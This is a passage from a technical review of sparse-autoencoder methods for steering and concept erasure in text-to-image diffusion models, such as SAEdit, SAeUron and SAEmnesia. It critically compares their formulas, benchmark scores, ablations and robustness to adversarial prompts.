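$$p' = \mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{Enc}(p) + \omega u\big) = \hat{p} + \omega\, W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, u .$$

Because the decoder is linear, this edit adds the same vector, $W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,u$, scaled by the strength $\omega$, to every token that receives it. The SAE helps find the vector, but applying it is ordinary steering. The formula also drops the reconstruction error, so $\omega = 0$ gives $\hat{p}$, which equals the original vector $p$ only if the SAE reconstructs it perfectly. This contradicts Kamenetsky and colleagues' statement that $\omega = 0$ restores the original vector.

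A user can choose any value of $\omega$, which makes the strength continuous in a way that "a slight smile" and "a wide grin" are not. To protect the layout, the program also increases the strength during denoising:

$$\omega_t = \min\big(e^{t\omega} - 1,\ 15\,\omega\big).$$

If $t$ counts the steps and $\omega$ is 0.1, the strength is 0.11 at step 1 and 0.65 at step 5, and it stays at its maximum of 1.5 from step 10. The edit is therefore weakest while the composition forms, which fits Tinaz and colleagues' results on timing. The text encoder still runs only once, but the image network receives a different embedding at each step until the strength reaches its maximum.

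The schedule accounts for part of the precision. In one example, an edit meant to make a person look angry used the direction from 100 pairs. At constant strength, it also changed the hair colour, the necklace and the texture of the dress. With the schedule, these details stayed the same. Across the whole test set, the schedule lowered LPIPS at intermediate strengths and kept the edit about as visible.

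### Comparing SAEdit with other editors

The test set had 63 portraits and 432 portrait-edit pairs, each tested at three or more strengths. Kamenetsky and colleagues measured preservation with LPIPS and the edit with a VQA score, in which a model that answers questions about images estimates how well the picture fits the edited description. They report that SAEdit balanced the two better than any of the other editors, which included Concept Sliders, FluxSpace (which edits inside the image network), and Flux Kontext (which follows written instructions). In a user study, participants compared sets of images at three strengths from SAEdit and one rival. The table gives the share of comparisons that SAEdit won.

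| Rival | Better preservation | Clearer, more gradual edit | Preferred overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flux Kontext, strength set through guidance | 73% | 71% | 70% |
| Flux Kontext, strength set through wording | 60% | 68% | 70% |
| Concept Sliders on FLUX | 71% | 67% | 71% |
| FluxSpace | 59% | 92% | 93% |

The study collected 390 responses. If they were spread evenly over the four rivals, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so the 59 and 60 percent for preservation are barely distinguishable from a tie. Flux Kontext is also at a disadvantage in a test of gradual change, because it has no built-in control for edit strength and the researchers had to improvise one.

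None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the SAE. The obvious control would be a dense direction, computed by subtracting the T5 vectors of the same 100 prompt pairs and applied to the same token with the same schedule. Kamenetsky and colleagues show only example pictures in which interpolating T5 embeddings directly gave too weak an edit or changed other things. The measured ablation removes the extra prompt pairs and the schedule, but not the SAE. Most of the advantage may therefore come from averaging many pairs, editing one token and starting gently.

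### Deciding whether to intervene

Unlike a requested edit, concept erasure has to run on every user's prompts, most of which don't contain the unwanted concept. Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, use SAE features to decide which prompts to leave unchanged. Their SAE works on an intermediate layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder and has 524,288 features, 64 of which are active on each token.

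For each concept to be erased, the method lists the features that fire most strongly on any of its tokens, then removes those that are also among the strongest for a concept to be kept. For example, "Bill Clinton" was one of the 50 celebrities to be erased, and "Bill Murray" was among those to be kept. The comparison removes any feature that fires strongly on "Bill" in both names and leaves the features specific to Clinton. The method then multiplies the remaining features by a negative number, such as −2, and decodes the result.

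That would still damage harmless prompts, since they would pass through an imperfect SAE. Tian and colleagues therefore compare the altered reconstruction with the original vector. Suppose one of the listed features fires at 1 and its direction has length one. Multiplying it by −2 shifts the reconstruction by 3, which adds about 9 to the squared error. On a prompt where no listed feature fires, only the SAE's usual error remains. A large error thus indicates the unwanted concept, and a threshold separates the two cases. If the error is small, the program discards the reconstruction and passes on the original vector. (The printed rule assigns 1 to small errors and 0 to large ones. If 1 means that the concept is present, the inequality is the wrong way round.)

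With 50 celebrities erased, a face recogniser identified none of them in the pictures. For 100 other celebrities, the pictures were indistinguishable from the original generator's by the kernel inception distance, a measure similar to FID but suited to smaller collections. The result for these 100 is weaker evidence, because the researchers had used the same names to decide which features to spare. The better test is a set of 10,000 prompts from real users, which the researchers hadn't used to train the SAE. On these prompts the method had an FID of 0.91, while the next best method, CPE, had 4.18. With the threshold set so that the program missed no erased concept, and the multiplier below −2, it left more than 95 percent of these prompts unedited.

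In tests on explicit content, a detector found 18 exposed body parts in images generated from I2P prompts, down from 743. Adversarial prompts had an attack success rate of 12.61 percent, compared with 21.13 percent for the best of the five other methods.

The gate makes the method precise about which prompts it changes, but it doesn't protect the rest of a picture once the method intervenes. When Tian and colleagues compared layers, erasing a celebrity at layers 6 to 10 replaced the person and kept the requested setting, such as an oil painting or an official photo. Erasing an artist's style at the same layers produced a photograph of a person, although the original pictures contained no people. The scores for erased concepts wouldn't reflect this, because they measure only whether the style is gone.

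### A block of coordinates for each concept

An SAE trained without labels may have no usable feature for the concept a user wants. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) fix the list of concepts in advance, as SAEmnesia does for image activations. They wrote about 1,500 prompts by combining attributes such as hair colour, pose, place and a held object, and collected Stable Diffusion 3.5's embeddings of these prompts. Each embedding covers the whole prompt and has about 1.3 million numbers.

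Each concept gets its own block of ten coordinates, which holds the same ten learned numbers for every prompt that contains the concept and zeros for every other prompt. Training adjusts these numbers and a decoder matrix together so that the decoder reproduces the prompt embeddings. There is no encoder, and training takes about 12 minutes on one graphics card.

The formula is simpler than the ten coordinates suggest. Let $y_k$ be the ten numbers for concept $k$, and $W_k$ the part of the decoder that reads them. The reconstruction of a prompt with the set of concepts $S$ is

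$$\hat{x} = \sum_{k \in S} W_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y_k) = \sum_{k \in S} v_k .$$

Since $y_k$ is the same in every prompt, each concept always contributes the same vector $v_k$, and one coordinate per concept could express the same sums. Extra coordinates in this version could at most change how training proceeds, although El Harzli and colleagues suggest that larger blocks might separate concepts more finely. Extra coordinates would expand what the sums can express if an encoder set their values for each prompt, an extension that the researchers describe but did not train.

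The program changes dark hair to blond by subtracting one fixed vector and adding another. El Harzli and colleagues inspected more than 50 pictures of this swap. The hair colour was right in all of them, including for combinations of hair, eyes and setting that were absent from the training prompts. They concede that hair colour may be an easy case. In example pictures, they also replaced a gun in a character's hand with a coffee cup.

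They add that the edits are "not always neutral" for the rest of the image, but they don't measure how much else changes or compare the method with other editors. So designing a block to represent one concept doesn't guarantee that an edit will change only that concept. One likely reason is that $v_k$ is a single average vector used in every context. In T5, the vector for "girl" already depends on the words around it, so "blond" affects many tokens, and its effects vary between sentences in ways that an average can't reproduce.

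### From a changed word to a changed picture

Even a perfect edit of one token can spread in the image network. Suppose that an edit adds $\delta$ to the vector for "woman". In cross-attention, an image position $x$ gives this word a weight $a$. The edit multiplies the odds $a/(1-a)$ by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{(Qx)\cdot(K\delta)}{\sqrt{m}}\right).$$

The edit therefore changes both how much each position draws on the word and what the position receives from it. If "woman" had a weight of 2 percent at a background position and the exponent is 2, the weight rises to 13 percent. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 mix text and image tokens differently, but every image position can still draw on the edited word. A token-level edit applies to a noun, and the image network determines which parts of the picture belong to that noun. An intervention on image activations can at least confine the direct change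 to a mask.

This can cause unwanted changes when an edit combines concepts in an unusual way. When Kamenetsky and colleagues added a beard to a woman, the generator drew a man, and when they made a dog green, it looked like a cartoon. They suspect that the SAE can't separate concepts that the generator itself ties together. The direction could also be the cause, because prompts about beards mostly describe men, so their average may include "man". Giving the generator the prompt "a woman with a beard" without an edit would help distinguish the two explanations. The failure didn't affect the scores, because the test set applied beards and baldness only to men. Strong edits also cause unwanted changes with ordinary combinations. In Kim and Ghadiyaram's winter scene, the design of the bench under the tree changed along with the weather.

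The same freedom helps when an edit requires a new layout. Surkov and colleagues couldn't make a lying dog jump by adding vectors inside its outline. Kim and Ghadiyaram used the concept prompt "Full shot" to change a close-up of a dog into a full-body view without changing the head's appearance. This is only one example, and a camera angle isn't a pose, but it shows why changing the description can do things that patch-by-patch changes can't, since the image network redraws the whole picture to fit the new text.

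Edit directions found in a text embedding can be reused across generators, within limits. Kamenetsky and colleagues applied their T5 directions to FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 without further training, but published only example images for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Olson and colleagues trained an SAE on the combined output of that model's three text encoders and found the model much harder to steer than Stable Diffusion 1.4. Many of the features had no recognisable meaning. Editing the output of only one encoder leaves the other two outputs describing the original scene, which probably matters little for adding a smile and more for removing an object.

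## Erasing objects and styles with features found without labels

SAeUron, a concept-erasure method that Cywiński and Deja published at ICML in 2025, changes activations inside the U-Net and leaves the text embedding unchanged. Its SAEs learn without labels, so the researchers have to match features to concepts after training. Cassano and colleagues later used SAeUron as their baseline.

### From a list of prompts to an erased concept

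Cywiński and Deja use the version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned for the UnlearnCanvas benchmark. They train one SAE per block on activations pooled from every denoising step, whereas Tinaz and colleagues had trained separate SAEs for three moments of denoising. Each feature therefore has the same decoder direction throughout a run, and the researchers can track when it fires. Some features fire mostly in the early steps and others mostly in the middle and late ones.

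To find the features for a style, they generate the same 20 scenes, such as a dog in aviator goggles piloting an aeroplane, in each of the 50 styles. Because only the style changes, a feature that fires more on the Van Gogh set is probably related to his style. The comparison for objects is less reliable because the scenes change along with the object. If the horse prompts mention prairies more often than the others do, a prairie feature can score well for "horse".

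The program first discards dead features and those that fire unusually often, then ranks the rest by importance score. An earlier draft took every feature above a chosen percentile, but the published version takes a fixed number. It takes one feature for each style and from 1 (cats) to 30 (trees and waterfalls) for each object, with an average of 15.25 per object. The program repeats the selection at every denoising step, so the single feature used for a style can differ from step to step.

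The program then multiplies each chosen feature by $\gamma\mu_i$ wherever it exceeds its average on the validation set. As before, $\gamma$ is negative and $\mu_i$ is the feature's average on pictures of the concept.

Both averages are taken over all image positions, including those where the feature does not fire. Suppose an object feature fires at 4 on a tenth of the positions in pictures of its object, and one validation picture in 20 shows that object. The feature's average is then 0.4 on those pictures and 0.02 on the whole set. Almost any firing exceeds 0.02, so the condition does little to protect a dog on which a cat feature fires faintly.

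The strength of an edit also depends on the feature's average activation, so the multipliers for styles and objects can't be compared directly. Cywiński and Deja use $\gamma = -1$ for every style and between −5 and −30 for objects. A style feature that fires at 4 on 80 percent of positions has an average of 3.2, so $\gamma = -1$ multiplies its activation by −3.2. The object feature has an average of 0.4, so $\gamma = -20$ multiplies its activation by −8. In this example the object edit is 2.5 times as strong, although its multiplier is 20 times as large.

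### What the chosen features respond to

The main evidence that these features belong to their concepts comes from the classifier test and heat maps. About two features per object were enough to recognise the object at most steps, although random features also did better than chance. The result was stronger for styles, where the classifier was about as accurate with one feature per style as with all 20,480, so one feature seems to hold most of the SAE's information about a style. Accuracy also rose later in denoising for styles than for objects, which fits Tinaz and colleagues' finding that layout forms before style.

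Features for objects often respond to parts of the object. Dog features fire on ears or paws, and GPT-4o, working from heat maps, described three rabbit features as responding to the animals' faces, eyes and ears. Such features can be selective without being centralised, since none covers the whole animal. When Cassano and colleagues computed importance scores for "flowers" with SAeUron's SAE, the best feature scored only 0.0166, and many others scored about the same.

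### Comparison with methods that change the generator

Cywiński and Deja compared SAeUron with nine methods that don't use SAEs, taking their scores from the UnlearnCanvas paper. Most of them fine-tune the generator. ESD trains it to steer away from the unwanted concept, CA trains it to draw a substitute, and EDiff treats erasure as two nested optimisation problems. FMN changes only attention layers. SalUn and SHS find the weights that matter most for the concept and adjust them. SPM adds small adapters to the network, UCE computes new cross-attention weights with a formula, and SEOT edits the text embedding.

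In the table, "erased" is unlearning accuracy, and the average also includes the two retain accuracies. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Styles erased | Styles, average | Objects erased | Objects, average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SalUn | 86.26 | 90.58 | 86.91 | 94.28 |
| SAeUron | 95.80 | 98.10 | 78.82 | 89.96 |
| SPM | 60.94 | 79.22 | 71.25 | 81.23 |
| SHS | 95.84 | 73.18 | 80.73 | 76.62 |
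| EDiff | 92.42 | 88.42 | 86.67 | 76.39 |
| CA | 60.82 | 83.18 | 46.67 | 72.92 |
| FMN | 88.48 | 63.95 | 45.64 | 69.91 |
| SEOT | 56.90 | 78.63 | 23.25 | 67.18 |
| ESD | 98.58 | 91.17 | 92.15 | 64.05 |
| UCE | 98.40 | 68.78 | 94.31 | 56.11 |

SAeUron's strength is preserving what it isn't meant to erase. After it erased a style, the classifiers still recognised 99.10 percent of the other styles and 99.40 percent of the objects. ESD erased slightly more styles, but the classifiers then recognised only 80.97 percent of the others. On objects, SalUn beat SAeUron on all three measures, so SAeUron's lead in the overall average (94.03 to 92.43) comes entirely from its results on styles.

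The object result may also be too high. Cassano and colleagues reran SAeUron from the public checkpoints and code. More objects counted as erased than in the original, 87.16 percent, but retention fell to 85.57 percent for other objects and 74.14 percent for styles. These three figures average 82.29, and with that object score SAeUron's overall average would be about 90.2, below SalUn's. Cassano and colleagues list the published multipliers for SAeUron, so the multipliers don't explain the difference. The two runs may have treated the reconstruction error differently, since dropping it would affect every picture, but nobody has tested this.

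SAeUron needs fewer computing resources to run than most other methods. It uses 2.8 gigabytes of graphics memory and 0.2 gigabytes of storage, compared with 30.8 and 4.0 for SalUn, and slows generation by about 2 percent. The other methods also train a separate model for each concept, whereas SAeUron uses the same two SAEs for all 70.

These scores compare complete methods, so they can't show how much of SAeUron's success is due to localised features. SalUn changes the weights once, while SAeUron changes activations at every step, only where a feature fires, with settings tuned for each object. To test localisation, researchers would have to keep SAeUron's timing, locations and settings fixed and vary only the direction in which activations are changed, for example by using random active features or a dense direction, but Cywiński and Deja report neither control.

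### Deleting the features is not enough

Cywiński and Deja varied the number of features and the multiplier for cats, dogs and towers. The table shows the share of pictures that counted as erased for some of these combinations, averaged over the three objects.

| Features suppressed | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = -5$ | $\gamma = -10$ | $\gamma = -20$ | $\gamma = -30$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
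| 1 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 16.3 | 61.3 | 51.7 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 55.0 | 43.7 | 69.0 | 70.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 73.3 |
| 20 | 8.7 | 73.7 | 94.3 | 95.7 | 76.0 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 97.0 | 78.7 |

A multiplier of zero only removes the features' contributions. Even with 30 features set to zero, the classifier still recognised more than 90 percent of the objects, so the generator must also get a concept like "cat" from other sources, such as other features, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, or other blocks. The negative multiplier seems to work by overriding these sources.

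Using more features generally erased more but also did more damage. The classifier still recognised about 98.8 percent of other objects when the edit used one feature, at every multiplier, but 92.7 percent when it used 30 features and a multiplier of −30.

Cywiński and Deja call the method robust to both settings because a broad range gives high scores. But at $\gamma = -20$, erasure was 95.7 percent with 20 features, 78.7 percent with 25, and 97.0 percent with 30. If a single object caused the drop, its own score must have fallen by about 50 points. One possible reason is that the classifier has to choose a label even for an empty picture. If it tends to label empty pictures "towers", for instance, removing towers more thoroughly could lower the measured erasure.

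### Why styles come out better than objects

SAeUron's average is 8.1 points higher for styles than for objects. SalUn, SPM, SHS and FMN all score higher on objects than on styles, so the gap must have something to do with how SAeUron works.

Tuning can't explain the gap between objects and styles. Cywiński and Deja chose the number of features and the multiplier separately for each object, but used the same two settings for all 50 styles. Without this advantage for objects, the gap would probably be wider.

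Confusion between similar animals explains only a small part of the gap. Cywiński and Deja published the accuracy on each object after erasing each of the others. When they erased cats, the classifier recognised none of the dogs and 3.0 percent of the rabbits. It recognised 4.2 percent of the cats after they erased dogs, and none after they erased rabbits. Erasing fishes, frogs or rabbits also lowered accuracy on the other two. Ten such pairs of erased and retained animals, out of 380 pairs of objects, account for 47 percent of the accuracy lost on retained objects. Without the loss in these ten pairs, the average for objects would have been only 0.7 points higher.

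Erasing either cats or dogs can damage images of the other, and the researchers traced part of this damage to feature 17704, which fires on the heads of both animals. In the first 10 of 100 denoising steps, its importance score is high enough for it to be selected for both concepts. In later steps, the features selected for one animal fire weakly or not at all on the other. The SAE may have no better feature for the early steps, when the generator has barely begun to form the animal.

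The grid of settings doesn't show damage on this scale. For the setting used for cats, one feature at −15, it lists an average of 98.8 percent retention of other objects across cats, dogs and towers. The pairwise results imply 87.5 percent for cats, so the average could be at most 95.8 percent even if erasing dogs and towers did no damage. The grid presumably used the validation prompts, on which the researchers tuned the settings, and the damage may be greater on new prompts.

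Most of the gap comes from five objects that SAeUron often failed to erase. After the edit, the classifier still recognised 91.4 percent of humans, 73.0 percent of statues, 67.2 percent of trees, 53.4 percent of butterflies and 50.0 percent of towers. Erasure averaged 94.1 percent for the other 15 objects, close to the 95.8 percent for styles.

A natural explanation is that a style is a uniform texture, which one feature can capture at every patch, whereas an object has a bounded shape made of different parts. The classifier test supports the part about styles, since a single feature identified a style about as well as the whole dictionary did. The object results fit less well, since SAeUron removed cats, jellyfish and sandwiches almost completely despite their bounded shapes. Trees and the sea are more like textures, yet trees were among the worst cases and the sea, at 77.8 percent, was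 below average.

The choice of block probably matters too. When Cywiński and Deja bypassed the style block, the style almost vanished, but objects remained visible when they bypassed the object block. An SAE at the object block can't remove information that reaches the image through other parts of the model. This would also explain why deleting the features had so little effect. Researchers could test this by suppressing the features of an object that is hard to erase at several blocks at once.

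### Do objects with fewer features allow cleaner edits?

The published settings allow a rough check of whether centralisation helps. Seven objects (cats, dogs, fishes, butterflies, flames, rabbits and frogs) needed five features or fewer. On average, SAeUron erased 90.1 percent of these and left 91.6 percent of other objects recognisable. For the 13 objects that needed ten or more features, it erased 72.8 percent and left 97.5 percent of other objects recognisable. Fewer features thus went with better erasure but more damage to other objects, which would be unexpected if centralisation made edits precise.

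The damage is more likely to come from similarity between the objects than from the number of features. Five of the seven objects are the animals that damaged one another when erased. For the other two, butterflies and flames, retention was 97.9 percent, about the same as for objects with many features. The cat feature isn't selective, and concentrating a concept in one feature doesn't help if that feature is also used for similar concepts. The number of features is also only a rough measure of centralisation, because the researchers chose it to maximise the scores.

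### Removing several concepts at once

A provider might have to remove many concepts from the same generator. Cywiński and Deja removed six styles in sequence: Abstractionism, Byzantine, Cartoon, Cold Warm, Ukiyoe and Van Gogh. SAeUron continued to erase them and retained most other concepts. Retention fell sharply for the fine-tuning methods, whose changes to the weights accumulate. They then removed 49 of the 50 styles together, repeating the test for three randomly chosen styles to keep. They report 99.29 percent erasure, with 96.67 percent accuracy on the remaining style and 95.00 percent on objects.

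This works partly because a picture normally has only one style, so few of the 49 suppressed features should fire on any given picture and the generator rarely undergoes many edits at once. The method is less well suited to objects. Cassano and colleagues used SAeUron to remove nine objects in sequence, including bears, cats, the sea and statues. By the end, erasure was 64 percent and average retention was 48.4 percent. With the published settings, removing nine objects requires suppressing up to 146 features at each step, about three times as many as removing the 49 styles requires.

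### Styles the autoencoder never saw

To test whether an SAE can erase concepts missing from its training data, Cywiński and Deja trained one on a random half of the styles. The generator itself still knew all 50. For the 25 styles in the SAE's training data, erasure was 99.76 percent and retention of other styles 99.23 percent. For the 25 unseen styles, these figures fell to 51.00 and 67.38 percent, while 98.36 percent of objects remained recognisable. (The combined row for all 50 styles gives only 80.74 percent for objects, which is impossible if both halves are above 98 percent.)

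Cywiński and Deja regard the 51 percent as evidence that the SAE generalises. It does show that some features are useful beyond the styles they were trained on, but half the pictures kept the unwanted style, and a third of the pictures in other styles lost their style. The top-ranked feature for an unseen style may belong to a similar style that the SAE did see, in which case suppressing it would damage that similar style.

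### Nudity, violence and adversarial prompts

SAeUron also did well at removing nudity, in a test outside UnlearnCanvas. Cywiński and Deja trained another SAE on activations from 30,000 ordinary captions and the prompts "naked man" and "naked woman". A detector found 18 exposed body parts in SAeUron's images for the I2P prompts, compared with 743 for the unedited generator and 28 for AdvUn, the best of the other methods they compared. FID on ordinary captions rose only from 14.04 to 14.37.

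The results were much worse for inappropriate content in general, including hate, harassment and violence. A second detector flagged 44.6 percent of SAeUron's pictures and 46.9 percent of the unedited ones. Receler, a method that adds small trained erasers to the network, reduced the flagged share to 26.4 percent. Cywiński and Deja suggest that their features correspond to visible things, such as a cat's whiskers, and that harassment has no fixed appearance for a feature to capture.

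They also tested adversarial prompts, using a program that searches for five extra tokens to bring back the erased concept. SAeUron's score for erasing styles hardly changed, but its score for objects dropped considerably. In Cassano and colleagues' rerun, the object score fell from 83.7 to 34.2 percent.

According to Cywiński and Deja, most of these attacks didn't restore the object. The pictures contained no object, so the classifier's label was close to random, and the attack counted as a success whenever the label happened to match. If the classifier guessed independently among 20 labels in each of the search's 40 rounds, the chance of at least one match would be $1 - (19/20)^{40}$, or 87 percent. The similarity between the pictures and the object's name rose only from 0.233 to 0.240 after successful attacks, which supports their view. But their view also implies that SAeUron often leaves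 nothing recognizable where the object should be, which counts as a success when unlearning accuracy is measured.

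## Training features to hold one concept each

SAeUron uses whatever features its SAE happens to learn, so it needs about 15 features for a typical object and sometimes picks the same feature for cats and dogs. SAEmnesia, a method by Cassano and colleagues, instead uses labels during training to tie each concept to one feature. This makes it the most direct test so far of whether better localised features produce better edits.

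### Tying a concept to a feature

SAEmnesia starts from an SAE trained without labels on activations from the block that SAeUron uses for objects. Cassano and colleagues compute every feature's importance score for each of the benchmark's 20 objects and 50 styles, and assign each concept to its highest-scoring feature. They then continue training with extra loss terms. Nobody has to label the training pictures by hand, because their prompts already name the object and the style.

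The main addition is the concept-assignment loss. For an activation from a picture that shows the set of concepts $T$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CA}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{c \in T} -\log \sigma(v_{i_c}), \qquad \sigma(v) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}},$$

where $v_{i_c}$ is the value of the assigned feature before TopK. The term is 0.69 if that value is 0, and 0.05 if it is 3, so training makes the horse feature fire strongly on pictures of horses. In a variant that applied the loss after TopK, where a feature outside the top 32 gets no gradient, only 66.85 percent of pictures counted as erased.

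This term doesn't penalise the horse feature for firing on dogs, or other features for firing on horses. It trains a feature to detect more of its concept, but doesn't by itself make the feature selective or the concept centralised. A small penalty on the total size of all feature values, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{L1}}$, indirectly discourages that extra activity.

The labels describe whole pictures, but the SAE processes one position at a time. As the paper describes the training, an activation from the meadow around a horse also carries the label "horse", and the loss rewards the horse feature for firing there, which works against spatial localisation. In the published heat maps for buildings and rabbits, the assigned feature still concentrated on the object, while the best feature of the unsupervised SAE covered only part of it.

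A decorrelation loss separates objects from styles. If $O$ and $S$ are the sets of features assigned to objects and styles, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DC}} = \frac{1}{|O|\,|S|}\sum_{i \in O}\sum_{j \in S} \rho(a_i, a_j),$$

where $a_i$ lists feature $i$'s values across a training batch and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. If the horse feature and the Van Gogh feature tend to rise and fall together, the term pushes them apart. It does nothing for cats and dogs, because both are objects. The printed formula also rewards negative correlations, so its minimum is at features that exclude each other, not at features that are unrelated.

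With the weights that worked best, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SAE}} + 3\,(\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CA}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DC}}) + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{L1}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SAE}}$ is the usual reconstruction loss with its correction for dead features. When Cassano and colleagues raised the weight of 3 to 10, the generator produced completely white images, so there is a limit to how hard one can push for localisation before the SAE stops describing the activations.

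To erase a concept, the program applies SAeUron's rescaling rule to the one assigned feature. Only the multiplier needs tuning, which takes 7 trial runs per concept. Trying the same 7 multipliers with every number of features from 1 to 30 takes 210 runs. The chosen multipliers average −6.6, compared with −21.25 for SAeUron, but the edits aren't necessarily smaller, because the rule also multiplies by the average activation, which the new loss raises.

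### How localised the features became

For "flowers", the highest importance score rose from 0.0166 to 0.0404, and one clear peak replaced many similar scores. But the feature's share of all activity is only about four percentage points higher on flower pictures than on others. The concept-assignment loss also directly rewards strong firing, which raises the assigned feature's score even if other features still carry information about flowers.

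Cassano and colleagues then repeated the nearest-neighbour test from SAeUron. At most denoising steps, a classifier that used only the top feature for each object was nearly as accurate as one that used all 20,480, so one feature per object is enough to recognise it. This does not show that the concept is centralised, because the other features may hold the same information. Researchers could test this by removing the assigned features and checking whether a classifier fails on the rest.

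An equally simple test would be to set the assigned feature to zero, which should erase the concept if the feature holds all of it. For objects, SAEmnesia uses multipliers from −1 to −20, so its edits always do more than zero the feature. They may work by overriding other sources of the concept, as SAeUron's edits seem to.

### The gain depends on the baseline

In the comparison by Cassano and colleagues, SAEmnesia raised the average score on objects from 82.29 to 91.51 percent. Style retention improved the most, from 74.14 to 88.48 percent. SalUn still had a higher average on objects.

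The SAeUron scores in that comparison come from a rerun and are much lower than those Cywiński and Deja published. In *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) also reran SAeUron, with its original training schedule, as a baseline for their method, SAEParate. The table shows all three sets of SAeUron scores for objects, in percent.

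| Method | Erased | Other objects retained | Styles retained | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SAeUron, as published | 78.82 | 95.47 | 95.58 | 89.96 |
| SAeUron, rerun for SAEmnesia | 87.16 | 85.57 | 74.14 | 82.29 |
| SAeUron, rerun for SAEParate | 77.35 | 95.68 | 95.20 | 89.41 |
| SAEmnesia | 94.65 | 91.39 | 88.48 | 91.51 |
| SAEParate | 95.20 | 95.91 | 94.26 | 95.12 |
| SalUn | 86.91 | 96.35 | 99.59 | 94.28 |

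The newer rerun agrees closely with the published scores. Against either set, SAEmnesia's advantage over SAeUron shrinks from 9.2 points to about 2. SAEmnesia now erases far more than SAeUron but preserves other objects and styles less well. On those figures, tying each object to one feature made erasure more thorough but not more precise.

The disagreement may still come from different treatment of the reconstruction error. Kim and colleagues state that they preserve this error, as Cywiński and Deja do, and the two groups' retention scores match. This explanation is still a guess. If SAEmnesia's edits dropped the error, its retention scores would also be too low.

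SAEmnesia's erasure score probably also counts many ruined pictures, since people later judged most of its edits to be corrupted. The example pictures in the SAEmnesia paper look clean, but Cassano and colleagues edited them more mildly, using a multiplier of −1 and intervening only in the last 25 steps to reduce artefacts. For the benchmark, they intervened at every step, mostly with stronger multipliers.

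On styles, SAEmnesia averaged 98.19 percent and SAeUron 98.10. SAeUron already used one feature per style, so the new training had little splitting to repair, and SAeUron's high score left little room for improvement.

### Several objects, and a less tidy concept

The gap between the methods is wider when a provider removes many objects. After nine removals in sequence, SAEmnesia's erasure was 92.4 percent and SAeUron's was 64 percent. Average retention was 60.9 percent for SAEmnesia and 48.4 percent for SAeUron.

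Retention of 60.9 percent is poor for a method that edits only nine features. When SAEmnesia erases a single object, it retains about 90 percent. If each of the nine features fired only on its own object, erasing more objects would hardly change pictures of the others. The 29-point drop therefore suggests that the features often fire on objects they weren't assigned to, which fits a loss that never penalises them for doing so.

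The single-feature design worked less well on nudity. Cassano and colleagues followed SAeUron's set-up, with "naked man" and "naked woman" as the only training prompts about nudity. On the I2P prompts, suppressing the top feature left 47 detections of exposed body parts, compared with 18 for SAeUron, which suppresses 205 features. Suppressing the top two features with a multiplier of −600 reduced the number to 9. Cassano and colleagues attribute the need for two features to the two training prompts, so what a person calls one concept can take up several features because several phrases described it in training.

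SAEmnesia also resisted adversarial prompts better than SAeUron. Against the attack that searches for five extra tokens, its object erasure score fell from 97.6 to 57.5 percent, a drop of 40 points, compared with about 50 for SAeUron. Against Ring-A-Bell, an attack that doesn't need access to the generator's internals, SAEmnesia's score stayed at about 97 percent, while SAeUron's fell from 82.0 to 79.5.

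### Labels or localisation?

Unlike SAeUron, SAEmnesia uses labels, gets extra training, concentrates concepts, and edits one feature rather than many. Any of these differences could lead to better results. Cassano and colleagues trained several variants that help separate their effects. The last column counts the denoising steps at which cats and dogs share their most active feature.

| Training | Erased | Other objects retained | Styles retained | Cat–dog overlap |
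|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SAeUron, rerun | 87.16 | 85.57 | 74.14 | 10 |
| Object labels only | 95.75 | 85.92 | 75.09 | 3 |
| Object and style labels | 90.90 | 92.11 | 86.46 | 14 |
| Both labels and decorrelation (SAEmnesia) | 91.75 | 93.16 | 88.60 | 10 |
| The same, trained from scratch | 92.95 | 91.48 | 88.12 | 3 |
| Object labels, competition among all features | 94.55 | 87.44 | 57.71 | 0 |

(The SAEmnesia row should match the main results, but the paper gives slightly different numbers in the two places.)

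Training with object labels alone raised erasure by almost nine points and left retention practically unchanged. Retention improved only when the researchers added labels for the 50 styles, which raised retention of styles by 11 points and of other objects by 6. The improvement therefore came from also teaching the SAE about what should be preserved, rather than from tying objects to single features. This is still a kind of gain in localisation, since style information may have moved out of the object features, but repeating it elsewhere would require a list of everything worth preserving.

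The variant in the last row enforces centralisation most literally. It replaces the concept-assignment loss with

$$-\log \frac{e^{v_{i_c}}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}},$$

where the sum runs over all features in the dictionary. To lower this loss, training has to raise the assigned feature and push down all the others. Cats and dogs then never shared their most active feature, yet the variant retained only 57.71 percent of styles, the worst result in the table. The likely reason is that the SAE needs those other features to describe the rest of the picture. Hence a training objective can separate concepts very well and make the edits much less precise.

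The overlap between cats and dogs doesn't predict the overall result either. SAEmnesia has the same overlap as SAeUron, and the version trained from scratch has far less overlap but scores slightly lower on average. Cassano and colleagues acknowledge that similar concepts still interfere with each other, and suggest a stronger decorrelation penalty for pairs that CLIP rates as similar.

Extra training is the least likely explanation. SAEmnesia did nearly as well when trained from scratch as when it started from a finished SAE. Kim and colleagues also trained SAeUron for 40 passes through the data instead of the original 5, and its average on objects fell slightly, from 89.41 to 88.64.

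### Separating concepts without assigning features

SAEParate also uses labels. Kim and colleagues train the SAE so that the whole pattern of active features differs from one concept to another, rather than reserving a feature for each concept. Any number of features can represent a concept.

They first summarise each picture at a given step by a single list of feature values:

$$r_i = \sum_p \alpha_{i,p}\, z_{i,p},$$

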